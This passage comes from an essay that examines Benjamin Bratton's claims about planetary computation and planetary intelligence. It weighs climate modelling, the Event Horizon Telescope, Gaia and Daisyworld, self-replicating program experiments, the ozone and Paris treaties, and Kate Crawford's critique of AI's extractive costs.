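Simulation is hardest to replace in working out how much of the warming people caused. Scientists have to compare the Earth with one on which nobody burned fossil fuels, which they can't observe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, made this comparison in 2021 and estimated that humans had caused about 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, almost exactly the amount observed. Blake and Gilman mention a rice farmer in the Ganges Delta whose fields are turning salty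 as the sea rises. The farmer can taste the salt without a computer, but connecting it with power stations on other continents takes a good deal of science.

So the first premise is too strong as Bratton states it. By the mid-1960s scientists had good reasons, mostly from instruments and hand calculation, to think that people were changing the atmosphere in a way that would warm the Earth. They then used computers to work out how large the effect was likely to be, what pattern it would have and how much of the observed warming it explained. These results made the existing idea much harder to reject, as telescope observations had done for Copernicus's theory.

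Bratton could answer that Arrhenius was also computing, which is clearly true in Bratton's broad sense of the word. But that answer would change the premise, which credits a planetary apparatus, and supercomputers specifically, rather than one man calculating by hand.

### How models help to make the data

Paul Edwards's history of climate science, *A Vast Machine* (2010), gives Bratton better support. Edwards shows that models help produce global data, although scientists are usually thought to gather data first and then test their models against them. He concludes that without models "there are no data" on the climate as a whole.

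Researchers have to calculate the Earth's average temperature from local readings, because no thermometer can measure it directly. Weather stations are plentiful in Europe but scarce in Africa and at the poles. Stations move, cities grow up around them and observers change their equipment. Sailors used to measure the temperature of the sea by hauling up buckets of water, which cooled on the way, and later measured water entering the ship's engine. To calculate a world average, researchers have to correct for these problems and estimate the temperature of places where nobody was measuring. Edwards calls this work "making data global".

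In a reanalysis, researchers run a modern weather model over past decades and repeatedly correct it with observations made at the time. The result gives the temperature, pressure and wind at every point on a grid, including points over empty ocean where the values come almost entirely from the model.

Satellite measurements still need models. Since the late 1970s, some satellites have measured microwaves from oxygen in the air, which researchers have to convert into temperatures. For years one such record showed slight cooling in the lower atmosphere. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that the satellites had been slowly losing height. Their correction changed the trend from −0.05°C to +0.07°C per decade.

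Researchers test climate models against data that other models helped to make. This is less circular than it sounds, because the models that correct for a ship's thermometer or a satellite's orbit don't assume that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Glaciers, boreholes and the dates on which plants flower also show warming, and that evidence doesn't come from weather models. Edwards expects researchers to keep publishing slightly different versions of the climate record within a narrow range, as they have so far, rather than arrive at a final, perfect one.

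Edwards supports Bratton's view that people know the climate through an enormous shared apparatus, but much of that apparatus is older than the computer. The title *A Vast Machine* comes from John Ruskin, who in 1839 imagined weather observers around the world working together as one machine. Callendar's averages also depended on models in Edwards's sense, and he calculated those averages by hand.

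The description of the Earth as a system is also open to question. In 2001 the Amsterdam Declaration, a joint statement by international research programmes, described the Earth as behaving like a single system. Chakrabarty reports that Bruno Latour and the Earth system scientist Tim Lenton have since asked whether it is one. Researchers also disagree about whether the system includes the planet's deep interior. Modellers have to set a boundary somewhere, but that doesn't prove the Earth itself has one.

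### From a warming Earth to the planetary

In Bratton's second premise, the concepts of the Anthropocene and the planetary depend on the fact of climate change. But when Paul Crutzen and Eugene Stoermer proposed the Anthropocene in 2000, they also listed dams, fertiliser, overfishing and the loss of forests. In 2023 a working group of geologists chose mud from Crawford Lake in Ontario to mark the start of the Anthropocene, mainly because the mud contains plutonium from nuclear tests, which can be detected without a climate simulation. A committee of their colleagues voted in 2024 against making the Anthropocene an official epoch.

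The claim that computers revealed the Earth as a system is false for Spivak's idea of planetarity, which she reached by thinking about migration and globalisation. It fits Chakrabarty's version better. He describes the Earth system as something nobody encounters physically and scientists reconstruct from satellite data, ice cores and very large datasets. Even so, he traces part of the idea's origin to James Lovelock, who was working on the search for life on Mars in 1965. Lovelock learned from new measurements that the Martian atmosphere was chemically inert. The Earth's air is a reactive mixture, and he inferred that living things must keep it that way. His idea came from comparing the two planets, although the French astronomers who made the measurements used a computer to turn their signals into spectra.

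Storey (2025) is more moderate than Bratton, writing that awareness of the planetary "also emerges" from data on climate change, alongside people's experience of ecological crisis.

Bratton's conclusion is also doubtful because something can be necessary for an idea without deserving the credit for it. Chakrabarty calls Earth system science a product of the Cold War and the space race, and NASA set up its first committee on the subject in 1983. By Bratton's reasoning, the planetary would also be an achievement of rocketry, or of the American defence budget. It is fairer to say that computers let people measure the planetary and predict some of its behaviour. The moral consequences require a further step, because nobody can work out what they owe to a rice farmer from facts about an indifferent planet alone.

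### The Event Horizon Telescope

Bratton's second case does depend on computers throughout. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength it receives divided by the telescope's width. The Event Horizon Telescope received radio waves 1.3 millimetres long, and its most distant dishes were about 10,700 kilometres apart as seen from the galaxy M87. That gives a resolution of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, or 25 millionths of an arcsecond. The bright ring around M87's black hole is about 42 millionths of an arcsecond across, so an array nearly as wide as the Earth could just make it out.

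In April 2017 astronomers observed M87 from Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico, Chile and Spain. Their recordings were too large to send over the internet, so the teams flew the drives to Massachusetts and Germany. *Pluralising the Planetary* (Richardson and Munster, 2023) uses Edwards's term "data friction" for this kind of difficulty in moving data, which descriptions of planetary computing tend to leave out.

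A wave from M87 reached each dish at a slightly different moment, so computers shifted the recordings until they lined up and then compared them in pairs. Each pair measured how strongly one pattern of light and dark stripes is present in the image. The distance and direction between the two dishes determined the spacing and angle of the stripes. Five locations give only ten pairs, but the Earth's rotation let each pair measure a series of patterns during the night.

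This still left most of the patterns unmeasured, and infinitely many pictures would have fitted the data. The astronomers had to add assumptions, for example that the image was fairly smooth. Bratton points out that they knew what to look for because physicists had already simulated it, which created a risk that they would find a ring because they expected one. So the astronomers split into four teams that made images without consulting one another, and all four found a ring. They also tested their methods on invented data, including data for a plain disc, to check that the software didn't add a hole where there was none.

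Bratton says of the result that "the planet itself took the picture". He contrasts it with the Blue Marble, the Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth, which he describes as a human's picture of his own domain. Antikythera similarly compares the telescopes to the facets of an insect's compound eye. The planet's width did set the sharpness of the picture, and its rotation supplied much of the information. Nobody looked through a lens, and no person or country could have made the picture alone.

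But a sundial also depends on the Earth's rotation, and people don't usually say that the Earth is telling the time. The astronomers decided what to look at and which assumptions would fill the gaps. The Earth's atmosphere also made the observations harder, since water vapour absorbs these radio waves and the astronomers had to wait for good weather at all the sites at once. Bratton describes an array stretching from Greenland to Antarctica, but the Greenland dish joined only in 2018, and M87 never rises above the horizon at the South Pole.

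Saying that the planet took the photograph also leaves out a dispute over land. Two of the telescopes are on Mauna Kea, a mountain sacred to many Native Hawaiians. In 2019, protesters there blocked construction of another observatory. Richardson and Munster report a related criticism from Orit Halpern, who thinks projects like this one treat the planet as a medium for computing and make automated "planetary intelligence" look necessary.

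### Heidegger and the photograph of 1966

Bratton likes to contrast his view with Martin Heidegger's. In September 1966 Heidegger told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that photographs of the Earth from the Moon had shocked him. "We do not need atomic bombs," he said, "the uprooting of man is already here." He thought people need the earth as a ground to live on, and that modern technology turned it into one more object to measure and control. He saw the photographs as confirmation of this.

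Bratton replies that Heidegger was "probably right" about the effect but that "for us that's a feature, not a bug". He believes philosophy and science do their best work when they take people out of their own point of view, even if that is alienating. This doesn't show that people can do without the sense of home that Heidegger feared they were losing. Chakrabarty answers more directly that nobody can now think about where humans live while ignoring the planet as astronomers understand it. For example, the sea will force people out of a river delta even if nobody has photographed the Earth.

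Caygill's *Heidegger and the Automatic Earth Image* shows that the photographs are also poor evidence for what Heidegger saw in them. They came from Lunar Orbiter 1, an unmanned spacecraft that NASA had sent to map landing sites on the Moon. It developed its own film, scanned it with an electron beam and sent the result to Earth by radio. The plan included no pictures of the Earth. But the film developed faster than expected, which left time for extra photographs, and engineers in California proposed turning the spacecraft round to photograph the Earth. Boeing, which had built the spacecraft, refused until NASA accepted the financial risk. The spacecraft took the picture on 23 August. Newspapers printed it on its side, so that the Earth seemed to be rising over the Moon.

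Caygill concludes that Heidegger mistook a risky improvisation for proof of technology's complete control. This is convincing about the photograph but less so about Heidegger's wider fear, because people can end up living under a system they built by accident. Bratton says roughly this in his account of the Stack. Caygill's history also complicates the contrast between the Blue Marble and the black hole, since a robot had photographed the Earth from lunar orbit two years before any astronaut did.

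e-flux's *The Oikos of the Earth, the Nomos of the Black Hole* makes a more specific objection about Earthrise, the colour photograph that Apollo 8 astronauts took in 1968. On its account, the image helped to recast the Earth as a whole that experts could manage by computation. Some people certainly did draw that lesson, but they have had little success with the climate. Carbon dioxide has risen by about a third since Keeling began measuring it.

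### The "deep time of facts"

The charge that planetary computation neglects the "deep time of facts" comes from Peter Polack, a designer who was then a doctoral student at UCLA. He made it in *False Positivism*, his Real Life essay on *The Revenge of the Real*, Bratton's 2021 book about the pandemic. In October 2021, HOLO's *The Problem with Benjamin Bratton’s Planetary-Scale Computation* repeated the line but shortened his explanation. Polack had written that facts vary between places, have different histories and can change unpredictably "in response to interventions". HOLO left out the words about interventions, though most of his argument depends on them.

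Polack considers what happens when people act on a model. One model of Covid-19 in American prisons predicted high infection rates and overloaded hospitals. Some officials used it to justify releasing prisoners early, while others used it to argue for more surveillance inside, and the data could not show which response was right. People also change their behaviour when they know a system is measuring them, so the facts behind the model may no longer hold once somebody uses it.

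He extends this to climate models, arguing that scientists could not use them to guide interventions without spoiling the observations that keep them accurate. This claim is too broad, because publishing a forecast doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, Hansen's group used a climate model to predict that its haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree, and the Earth cooled by about that much. Polack's argument does apply to future emissions, which depend on politics and prices. Climate scientists mostly deal with this by running their models under several assumptions about what people will do.

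Polack's objection is therefore much stronger against Bratton's proposals for governing people through models than against Bratton's claim about climate science. Bratton grants part of the objection, since by Polack's account he treats models as simplifications for particular tasks. Polack replies that somebody still has to choose the task.

### Sensors and the places they measure

In *Program Earth* (2016), Jennifer Gabrys, a sociologist who studies environmental sensing, argues that sensors help to make the environments they measure, rather than simply revealing a planet that was already there. Her cases include a forest reserve in California where researchers tested networks of small sensors. Once a forest has such a network, its managers begin to see it as a set of quantities to track and adjust, and whatever the sensors miss becomes easier to ignore. As Richardson and Munster summarise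 her view, different datasets produce "multiple planets".

Taken literally, that last phrase conflicts with Bratton's argument, which depends on there being one planet for computers to reveal. Gabrys has the better case where measurement leads directly to action. If a city puts its air monitors along main roads, its officials will probably clean up those roads first, and the air will then differ from street to street partly because of where the monitors were. Keeling's instrument on Mauna Loa, however, does not affect the level of carbon dioxide it measures.

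Where sensors are placed can still distort a global result. The Arctic has few weather stations and is warming faster than anywhere else. One of the main temperature records used to leave most of it out, at a time when many people were saying global warming had paused. In 2014 Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way used satellite data to help fill the gaps, and their estimate of the warming since 1997 was two and a half times the record's. Gabrys's point accounts for the error, but Cowtan and Way could correct it only because the Arctic had been warming whether or not there were thermometers there.

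## Whether a planet can be intelligent

People use computers to measure the Earth, but Bratton also suggests that the planet itself is becoming intelligent through its life and machines together. He calls this capacity planetary sapience. It sounds similar to three older ideas, the noosphere, Gaia and the technosphere. Writers often treat the four as the same, but they are different claims, and different evidence would count against each.

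### Noosphere, Gaia, technosphere and sapience

The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin began using the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, in Paris in the 1920s. Vernadsky is best known for treating life as a single geological force, the biosphere, which reshapes air, water and rock. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) trace their proposal in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* back to him. They say he believed that even microbes have a little collective mental activity, but that such activity hardly affected the planet until humans developed science and industry.

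Vernadsky's claim is about chemistry, and it depends on human thought having greatly changed the flow of materials, which it has. People now move about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with 1.1 million tonnes that moved naturally. But that doesn't show that the minds responsible form a single mind, because millions of farmers can change the phosphorus cycle by each fertilising a field, without any agreement between them.

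Teilhard thought that minds were converging and expected evolution to end in their union with God, at what he called the Omega Point. Lasting disunity would count against this view, but he set no date by which disunity should end.

According to the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis, life keeps the Earth fit for life through negative feedback, in which a change sets off something that opposes it. Margulis denied that Gaia was an organism and called it an emergent property of organisms, the planet and the Sun. In 1987 Lovelock and three colleagues proposed one such feedback, in which algae in warm seas give off a sulphur gas that helps clouds form, and the clouds cool the water. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed two decades of measurements in 2011 and concluded that this feedback probably doesn't work, partly because cloud droplets form on so many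 other particles. Life has also made the Earth less fit for existing life. About 2.5 billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria built up in the air and was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive.

The geologist Peter Haff defines the technosphere as the linked systems of transport, communication, bureaucracy and so on that "metabolize fossil fuels and other energy resources". He thinks that most people have to do work that supports it, that it has to keep most of them alive, and that hardly any of them can change its course. None of this requires the technosphere to have a mind. If people regularly dismantled large and profitable parts of it on purpose, that would count against his view.

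In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton imagines a film of the Earth's history in which satellites and cables appear in the last moments. He calls them a "smart exoskeleton" that can calculate the planet's age and detect whether it is warming. His idea involves both knowing about the planet and steering it. There is good evidence for the knowledge, but the steering is mostly a hope, since he also writes that the system's main commercial purpose today is to predict individuals' next impulse. If knowledge kept accumulating but made little difference to what people did, planetary sapience would be a poor description of the Earth.

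### Five criteria and four stages

Frank, an astrophysicist, and his co-authors, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and Sara Walker, offer the most careful attempt to say what planetary intelligence would be. They define it as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, where that knowledge has become part of how the planet's connected systems work. They suggest that an intelligent planet would have five properties:

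- Emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict from the parts, and alters how the parts behave.
- Flows of information through the networks that join life to air, water and rock.
- Semantic information, which means something to the system that uses it.
- The organisation of a complex adaptive system, whose semi-independent parts adjust to patterns they jointly produce, and whose boundaries respond to signals.
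- Autopoiesis, or self-production, as when a cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry in.

The third property concerns semantic information. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information records how much knowing one thing narrows down another, whatever either is about. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, whose work Frank and his co-authors cite, count information as semantic only if a system needs it to keep existing. They test this by scrambling the link between the system and its surroundings and seeing whether the system does worse. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will starve if its sensing is scrambled, even though the sugar gradient still contains Shannon information.

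Frank and colleagues apply this to oxygen. A lifeless planet might have as much oxygen as the Earth, but the gas would not be a signal because nothing there would respond to it for its own benefit. On Earth, they suggest, changes in oxygen mean something to the biosphere as a whole. This is hard to assess because nobody can scramble a biosphere's oxygen sensing, and the things that plainly starve or suffocate are individual organisms. They also compare the ozone layer to a membrane, which they admit is highly speculative. A cell can change what it lets through its membrane as its needs change, but the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light regardless of what lives beneath it.

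They divide a planet's history into four stages:

| Stage | Relation to the planet | Example | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life has little influence | Earth before about 2.5 billion years ago | Close to chemical equilibrium |
| Mature biosphere | Life strongly shapes the other systems | Earth from then until industry | Rich in oxygen |
| Immature technosphere | Technology changes the planet by accident | Earth today | New pollutants, rising carbon dioxide |
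| Mature technosphere | A civilisation adjusts its technology to sustain itself and the biosphere | None known | Gases kept at chosen levels |

The present Earth ranks as less intelligent than it was when only microbes lived on it. It has plenty of networks and meaningful information, but industry is damaging the conditions it depends on, so the planet scores worse on self-production. This ranking comes from a sketch whose bars don't represent measurements.

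The argument about damage does have some mathematics behind it. A 2021 model by Ethan Savitch, Frank and others uses the ratio

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

where S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is emissions per person, N is the largest population the planet can hold, B is the natural birth rate and ΔT is the warming that the civilisation can tolerate. The top line gives the speed at which a full population would warm the planet. Dividing ΔT by that speed gives the time until the warming becomes intolerable, and γ compares this with the time the population takes to grow. When γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than it can cope with, and its numbers crash within a few generations. In one run that starts from the Earth of 1850, the trouble begins around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. Since the real climate is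 already changing quickly, the run is useful for showing how such a collapse might work but not for predicting when.

Self-production is the main criterion for intelligence in this scheme, and a single bacterium meets it, so "intelligence" comes close to meaning "life". Frank and his co-authors may not object, since they accept a broad definition of cognition that includes anything that takes in information, stores it and acts on it. If an intelligent planet must consider alternatives and choose between them, only the fourth stage comes near it, and there the people would be doing the considering.

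### Artificialization

Bratton calls the way machines enter this history artificialization, the deliberate composition of something that had previously only evolved. Nitrogen fixation is a simple example. For billions of years, living things relied mainly on microbes to turn nitrogen from the air into something they could use. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to do it with heat, pressure and a metal catalyst, and fertiliser factories have since transformed the nitrogen cycle. Bratton thinks people are now doing the same with intelligence. AI fits the definition less well, because nobody chose most of what a trained model can do.

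Bratton is inconsistent about the word "artificial". He first wants to reclaim it to mean designed rather than fake. Later in the essay, he follows the economist Herbert Simon and uses it for things that only resemble an original, such as a plastic diamond. He calls the real thing, such as a lab-grown diamond, "synthetic". So by his later usage, artificialization ought to produce synthetic intelligence.

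He also uses "synthetic" for thinking that people and machines do together. His example is the 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Bratton says Lee answered with an equally creative move in the next game, but the move that commentators celebrated was Lee's 78th in the fourth game, the only game he won. The example still works, because many Go players have said that studying programs changed how they see the board.

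### Life and intelligence as computation

Bratton, in his *Foreword* to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), asks whether life, intelligence and technology are three names for the effects of one process. The book broadly argues that they are, and that the process is computation. Agüera y Arcas told the Harvard Gazette that he means it "very literally" when he says brains are computers (*Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, 2025).

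In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. He designed a machine that uses a tape of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the offspring. Cells turned out to use DNA in both ways. Agüera y Arcas's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* describes the first successful computer run of von Neumann's design, in 1994. The machine occupied 6,329 squares of a grid, its tape filled another 145,315, and it needed 63 billion steps to reproduce.

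Living things have to cope with changing surroundings, including other living things. Those that predict what will happen next are more likely to survive, and Agüera y Arcas takes intelligence to be this kind of prediction. He told April Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that he isn't sure life and intelligence are different.

Finally, he proposes that both grow by symbiosis. Margulis championed the now accepted view that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another microbe. Agüera y Arcas sees the same pattern in the Industrial Revolution, when people joined with coal-burning engines, and in AI.

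### Self-copying programs from random code

His best-known evidence is an experiment he and his colleagues at Google ran to see whether reproduction could start by itself. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). The programs ran in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In this variant, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing or serve as data. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a loop.

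In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes and ran it. Because the instructions and the data were in the same place, the programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The computer then cut the string in half and put both halves back. It didn't reward programs for any behaviour. Bytes also changed at random, at a rate of 0.024 per cent.

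For a long time, not much seems to happen in such a soup. Then a program appears that copies itself over whatever it is paired with, and its descendants quickly take over. One such program, which the researchers tidied up for display, was a loop that copied a byte at a time while one pointer moved right and the other moved left. This wrote the copy backwards, but the program was a palindrome, so the copy matched the original.

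The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since a file full of copies shrinks far more than a file of random bytes. Takeovers happened in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers then tried to rule out luck. When they stopped runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 had been taken over, so the replicators were seldom there at the start. When they planted one working replicator in the soup, it took over 22 per cent of the time. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs were still taken over. They concluded that self-copying arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

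Self-replication didn't arise in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction and can in principle compute anything, but the shortest hand-written replicator in it was 60 bytes long. A variant allowed one of 25 bytes. No replicator emerged from random code in either language after billions of executions, though a hand-written one quickly took over each soup when planted there.

Agüera y Arcas treats the experiment in his book as a small model of symbiosis, in which bits of code join up into larger wholes. In July 2026 he helped to weaken that interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a group that includes him, built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, before it has spread. They could then ask how many programs a search has to go through, on average, before it finds one:

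| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction does six times better than blind chance but much worse than chance with a simple adjustment. Programs generated by chance never meet, so they can't be in symbiosis. A defender might object that the adjustment depends on knowledge of which bytes are instructions, which wouldn't be available in a real primordial soup. That objection is fair, although chemistry could also have made some ingredients more common than others. The team also blocked the merging of copied fragments beyond a low limit of complexity. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

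Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in this system is not a good model of the gene-swapping that matters in biology. The experiment is now poor evidence that symbiosis starts self-copying, though it is still good evidence that self-copying can begin without a designer or a goal. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds support for that second result, reporting that John Koza had found self-copying programs by random search decades before this experiment.

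### AI in the history of the planet

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas both place AI within a history of intelligence on Earth. Neither sets out the argument in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Living things compute.
2. Intelligence is computation that predicts, and evolution favours it.
3. The great advances in it came when separate things joined into larger wholes.
4. People and AI systems are now joining in this way.
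5. AI is therefore the latest stage in the history of intelligence on Earth.
6. Through that history, the Earth itself is coming to think.

The first premise depends on the broad sense of computation. The second is true only where the benefits of prediction outweigh the resources it uses. A young sea squirt, for example, uses a simple brain to swim, then absorbs most of it after settling on a rock for life. The third premise fits the complex cell well but not the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over a few million years through ordinary selection within one lineage.

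Agüera y Arcas defends the fourth premise in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book. He draws on the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed eight major transitions in evolution, including the origins of chromosomes and insect colonies. After a major transition, things that once reproduced separately can reproduce only as part of a whole. They also divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

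People and AI clearly divide work, and a trained model is a new way of storing information. The first condition is harder to meet, because people can still have children without a data centre. Agüera y Arcas answers that people depend on technology to survive. If a nuclear explosion in space burned out the electronics of the United States, he expects that supply chains would fail and huge numbers of people would die. He is probably right, but people also depend on wheat, and humans and wheat still reproduce separately. He is willing to count farming as a major transition too, but this makes his category broader than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's, so it is less surprising that AI belongs in it.

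The fifth step doesn't depend on the two before it. Organisms made AI and trained it largely on what they had written, so it is part of their history, as a bird's nest or a library is. Assembly theory, which Walker developed with the chemist Lee Cronin, is one way to make this precise. It counts the fewest joining steps needed to build an object when every part already made can be reused. The word BANANA takes four steps, because NA, once made, can be used twice. Walker and Cronin argue that objects needing many steps don't turn up in large numbers unless life, or something life has made, produces them. Computer chips are certainly objects of this kind. But the count concerns only how an object came to exist. A broken chip can score as high as a working one, so the count can't show that anything is intelligent.

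At the sixth step, description turns into metaphor. Some statements about the whole Earth are literally true, such as that it has an oxygen-rich atmosphere, which no single organism or forest has. Statements with verbs such as "know" and "discover" are literally true only if someone does the knowing. In its introduction to the book series, Antikythera writes of "this living, thinking planet", and says that "the planet discovers itself through computation" and that humans are "the vehicle" rather than the protagonist.

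One can test such sentences by naming the people involved and seeing whether anything is lost. In Bratton's example, an exoskeleton calculates the age of the planet. The geochemist Clair Patterson did this in the 1950s by measuring lead in meteorites, and got 4.55 billion years. Saying that the Earth found out its own age adds a feeling of grandeur, and perhaps a reminder that Patterson was made of the same stuff as the rocks, but it doesn't add a second discoverer. Bratton could reply that no individual knows how the climate works, and that the knowledge is spread over thousands of people and machines. But then the knower is a scientific community, which excludes nearly everything on the planet.

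### The objection from natural selection

Biologists made a related objection to Gaia. An eye is for seeing because animals that saw better left more offspring. The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle argued in 1981 that nothing similar could have given the Earth's feedbacks the purpose of keeping it habitable, because the Earth has no parents, offspring or rivals. Richard Dawkins added in 1982 that if planets had evolved to regulate themselves, we should expect a universe full of dead planets that had failed. He also argued that natural selection would favour cheats. If a plant used energy to make a gas that benefited the biosphere, a mutant that didn't make the gas would get the same benefit and could use the energy to produce more seeds.

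Lovelock replied with a model called Daisyworld, which he published with Andrew Watson in 1983. Black and white daisies grow on a grey planet whose sun is slowly getting brighter. Both grow best at 22.5°C and not at all below 5°C or above 40°C. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their patch of ground, while white ones reflect it and cool theirs. When the sun is weak, black daisies do better and their spread warms the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies do better and their spread cools the planet.

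In the standard version, ground under black daisies is 10°C warmer than ground under white ones. The two can coexist only if they grow equally fast, so their temperatures must be equally far from the ideal, at 27.5°C for black daisies and 17.5°C for white. The planet's average temperature then depends only on the mixture. It falls from about 26°C to about 19°C as white daisies replace black ones, even though the sun grows more than 80 per cent brighter. Without daisies, the planet would have warmed from about 5°C to about 51°C.

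Daisyworld shows that regulation doesn't require foresight or competition between planets. It also avoids the problem of cheats, but only because Watson and Lovelock built it so that what helps a daisy also helps the planet. David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson showed in 1998 that the regulation breaks down if the daisies can evolve to grow best at different temperatures, since they then adapt to the heat instead of correcting it.

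Doolittle later partly changed his mind. His 2017 article *Darwinizing Gaia* looks for a way that Gaia could have arisen by natural selection, although Frank and colleagues cite it for the view that Gaia could not have. He suggested that selection might act on processes such as the nitrogen cycle, regardless of which microbes carry them out. He compared the process to a song and the microbes to its singers, who can be replaced while the song goes on. Cycles don't have offspring, but some last longer than others, and these have more time to pick up features that help them last longer still. Doolittle acknowledged that this stretches the theory of natural selection to include survival without reproduction.

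The suggestion is reasonable for cycles, since the Earth has had many of them, but weaker for the planet as a whole. There is only one Earth, and people could only have found themselves on a planet that stayed habitable, so its long survival may be luck. Persistence also does little to give a thing a purpose, since a diamond can last for billions of years without having survival as a goal.

The objection has much less force against a mature technosphere. People give tools their purposes, and they could give a climate-control system its purpose in the same way, without any competition between planets. But that purpose would belong to the people who built the system, and people want different things. Frank and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty when they ask "sustainability for whom?"

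### An ant colony, the ozone treaty and the climate

Frank and his co-authors mention rock ants as an example of collective intelligence. When the ants' nest breaks, scouts look for a new one. A scout that finds a good site leads another ant there sooner than a scout that finds a poor one, so visitors build up faster at the better site. Once an ant there meets enough nestmates, it stops leading others one at a time and starts carrying them, which is about three times as fast. The colony usually picks the better site even if few of its ants have compared the two.

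The colony meets all five criteria, but on a much smaller scale than a planet. The choice emerges from the scouts' behaviour, information passes between them, that information matters to their survival, and the colony keeps itself going and guards its entrance against strangers. Colonies also reproduce and compete, so the objection from natural selection doesn't apply to them.

The treaty on the ozone layer is much closer to planetary scale. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty has ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances it controls. Scientists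 expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state in the 2060s.

The treaty has worked as a feedback loop, with a signal, a response and a correction on the scale of the planet's atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising when they should have been falling. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. This also counts somewhat against Haff, because people deliberately dismantled a profitable part of the technosphere, though it helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

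Frank and his co-authors call the ozone response only "nascent" because individuals and governments made the decisions locally. This is a strange reason, since ants also decide locally, and they write elsewhere that planetary intelligence wouldn't need a central authority. A better reason is that the treaty protects one layer of the atmosphere from one family of chemicals, and can't keep a whole civilisation going.

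The response to climate change has achieved much less than the response to CFCs, despite having far more knowledge to draw on. Fossil fuels provide about four fifths of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were only a convenience for a few industries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country also sets its own target and reports on its progress, with no penalty for missing the target. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026. Emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. The response has had some effect, because the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that year that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. By the five criteria, information is flowing and it plainly matters to survival, but the system is not yet maintaining the conditions it needs.

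Both treaties had something like the ants' quorum. The Montreal Protocol came into force once it had the support of at least eleven countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries with 55 per cent of emissions, and got them in less than a year. Once in force, the Montreal Protocol required its members to start cutting production on a fixed timetable, while the Paris Agreement required its members to submit plans.

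## What computing takes from the Earth and what it gives back

Computers help people measure climate change, but the power stations that supply them add to it. The best-known account of such harm is *Atlas of AI* (2021) by Kate Crawford, an Australian scholar of technology. Its subtitle refers to the "planetary costs" of artificial intelligence, by which Crawford means damage around the world, whereas Bratton uses "planetary" to describe the Earth as a physical system.

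In *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford begins at Silver Peak in Nevada, where a company pumps brine out of the ground and lets the sun evaporate it, leaving lithium for batteries. She then turns to the people who label images for low wages, and to warehouse workers who have to keep pace with software. Her chapter on data describes police mugshots that researchers used to test face recognition without asking the people in them. She concludes that AI is an extractive industry whose owners gain power by taking minerals, energy, work and records of people's lives, mostly from people with little say. This pattern is older than computers. Victorian engineers insulated undersea telegraph cables with gutta-percha, a latex from trees in Southeast Asia, and the demand for it wiped out much of the forest that supplied it.

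Crawford asks who the system harms and who gains power from it, while Bratton asks what people can learn with it and what they ought to use it for. Because they ask different questions, they could agree on every fact about a lithium mine and still write different books. In describing the Earth layer of the Stack, Bratton treats minerals as supplies that rival states try to secure and doesn't mention the people who live beside the mine. Crawford says little about what scientists have learned from the same machines.

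Crawford's method of following a supply chain shows that somebody is being harmed, but not how much of the harm AI causes. Lehuedé (2024), for instance, shares many of her concerns but acknowledges in *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that electric cars account for most of the demand for lithium.

### Electricity and emissions

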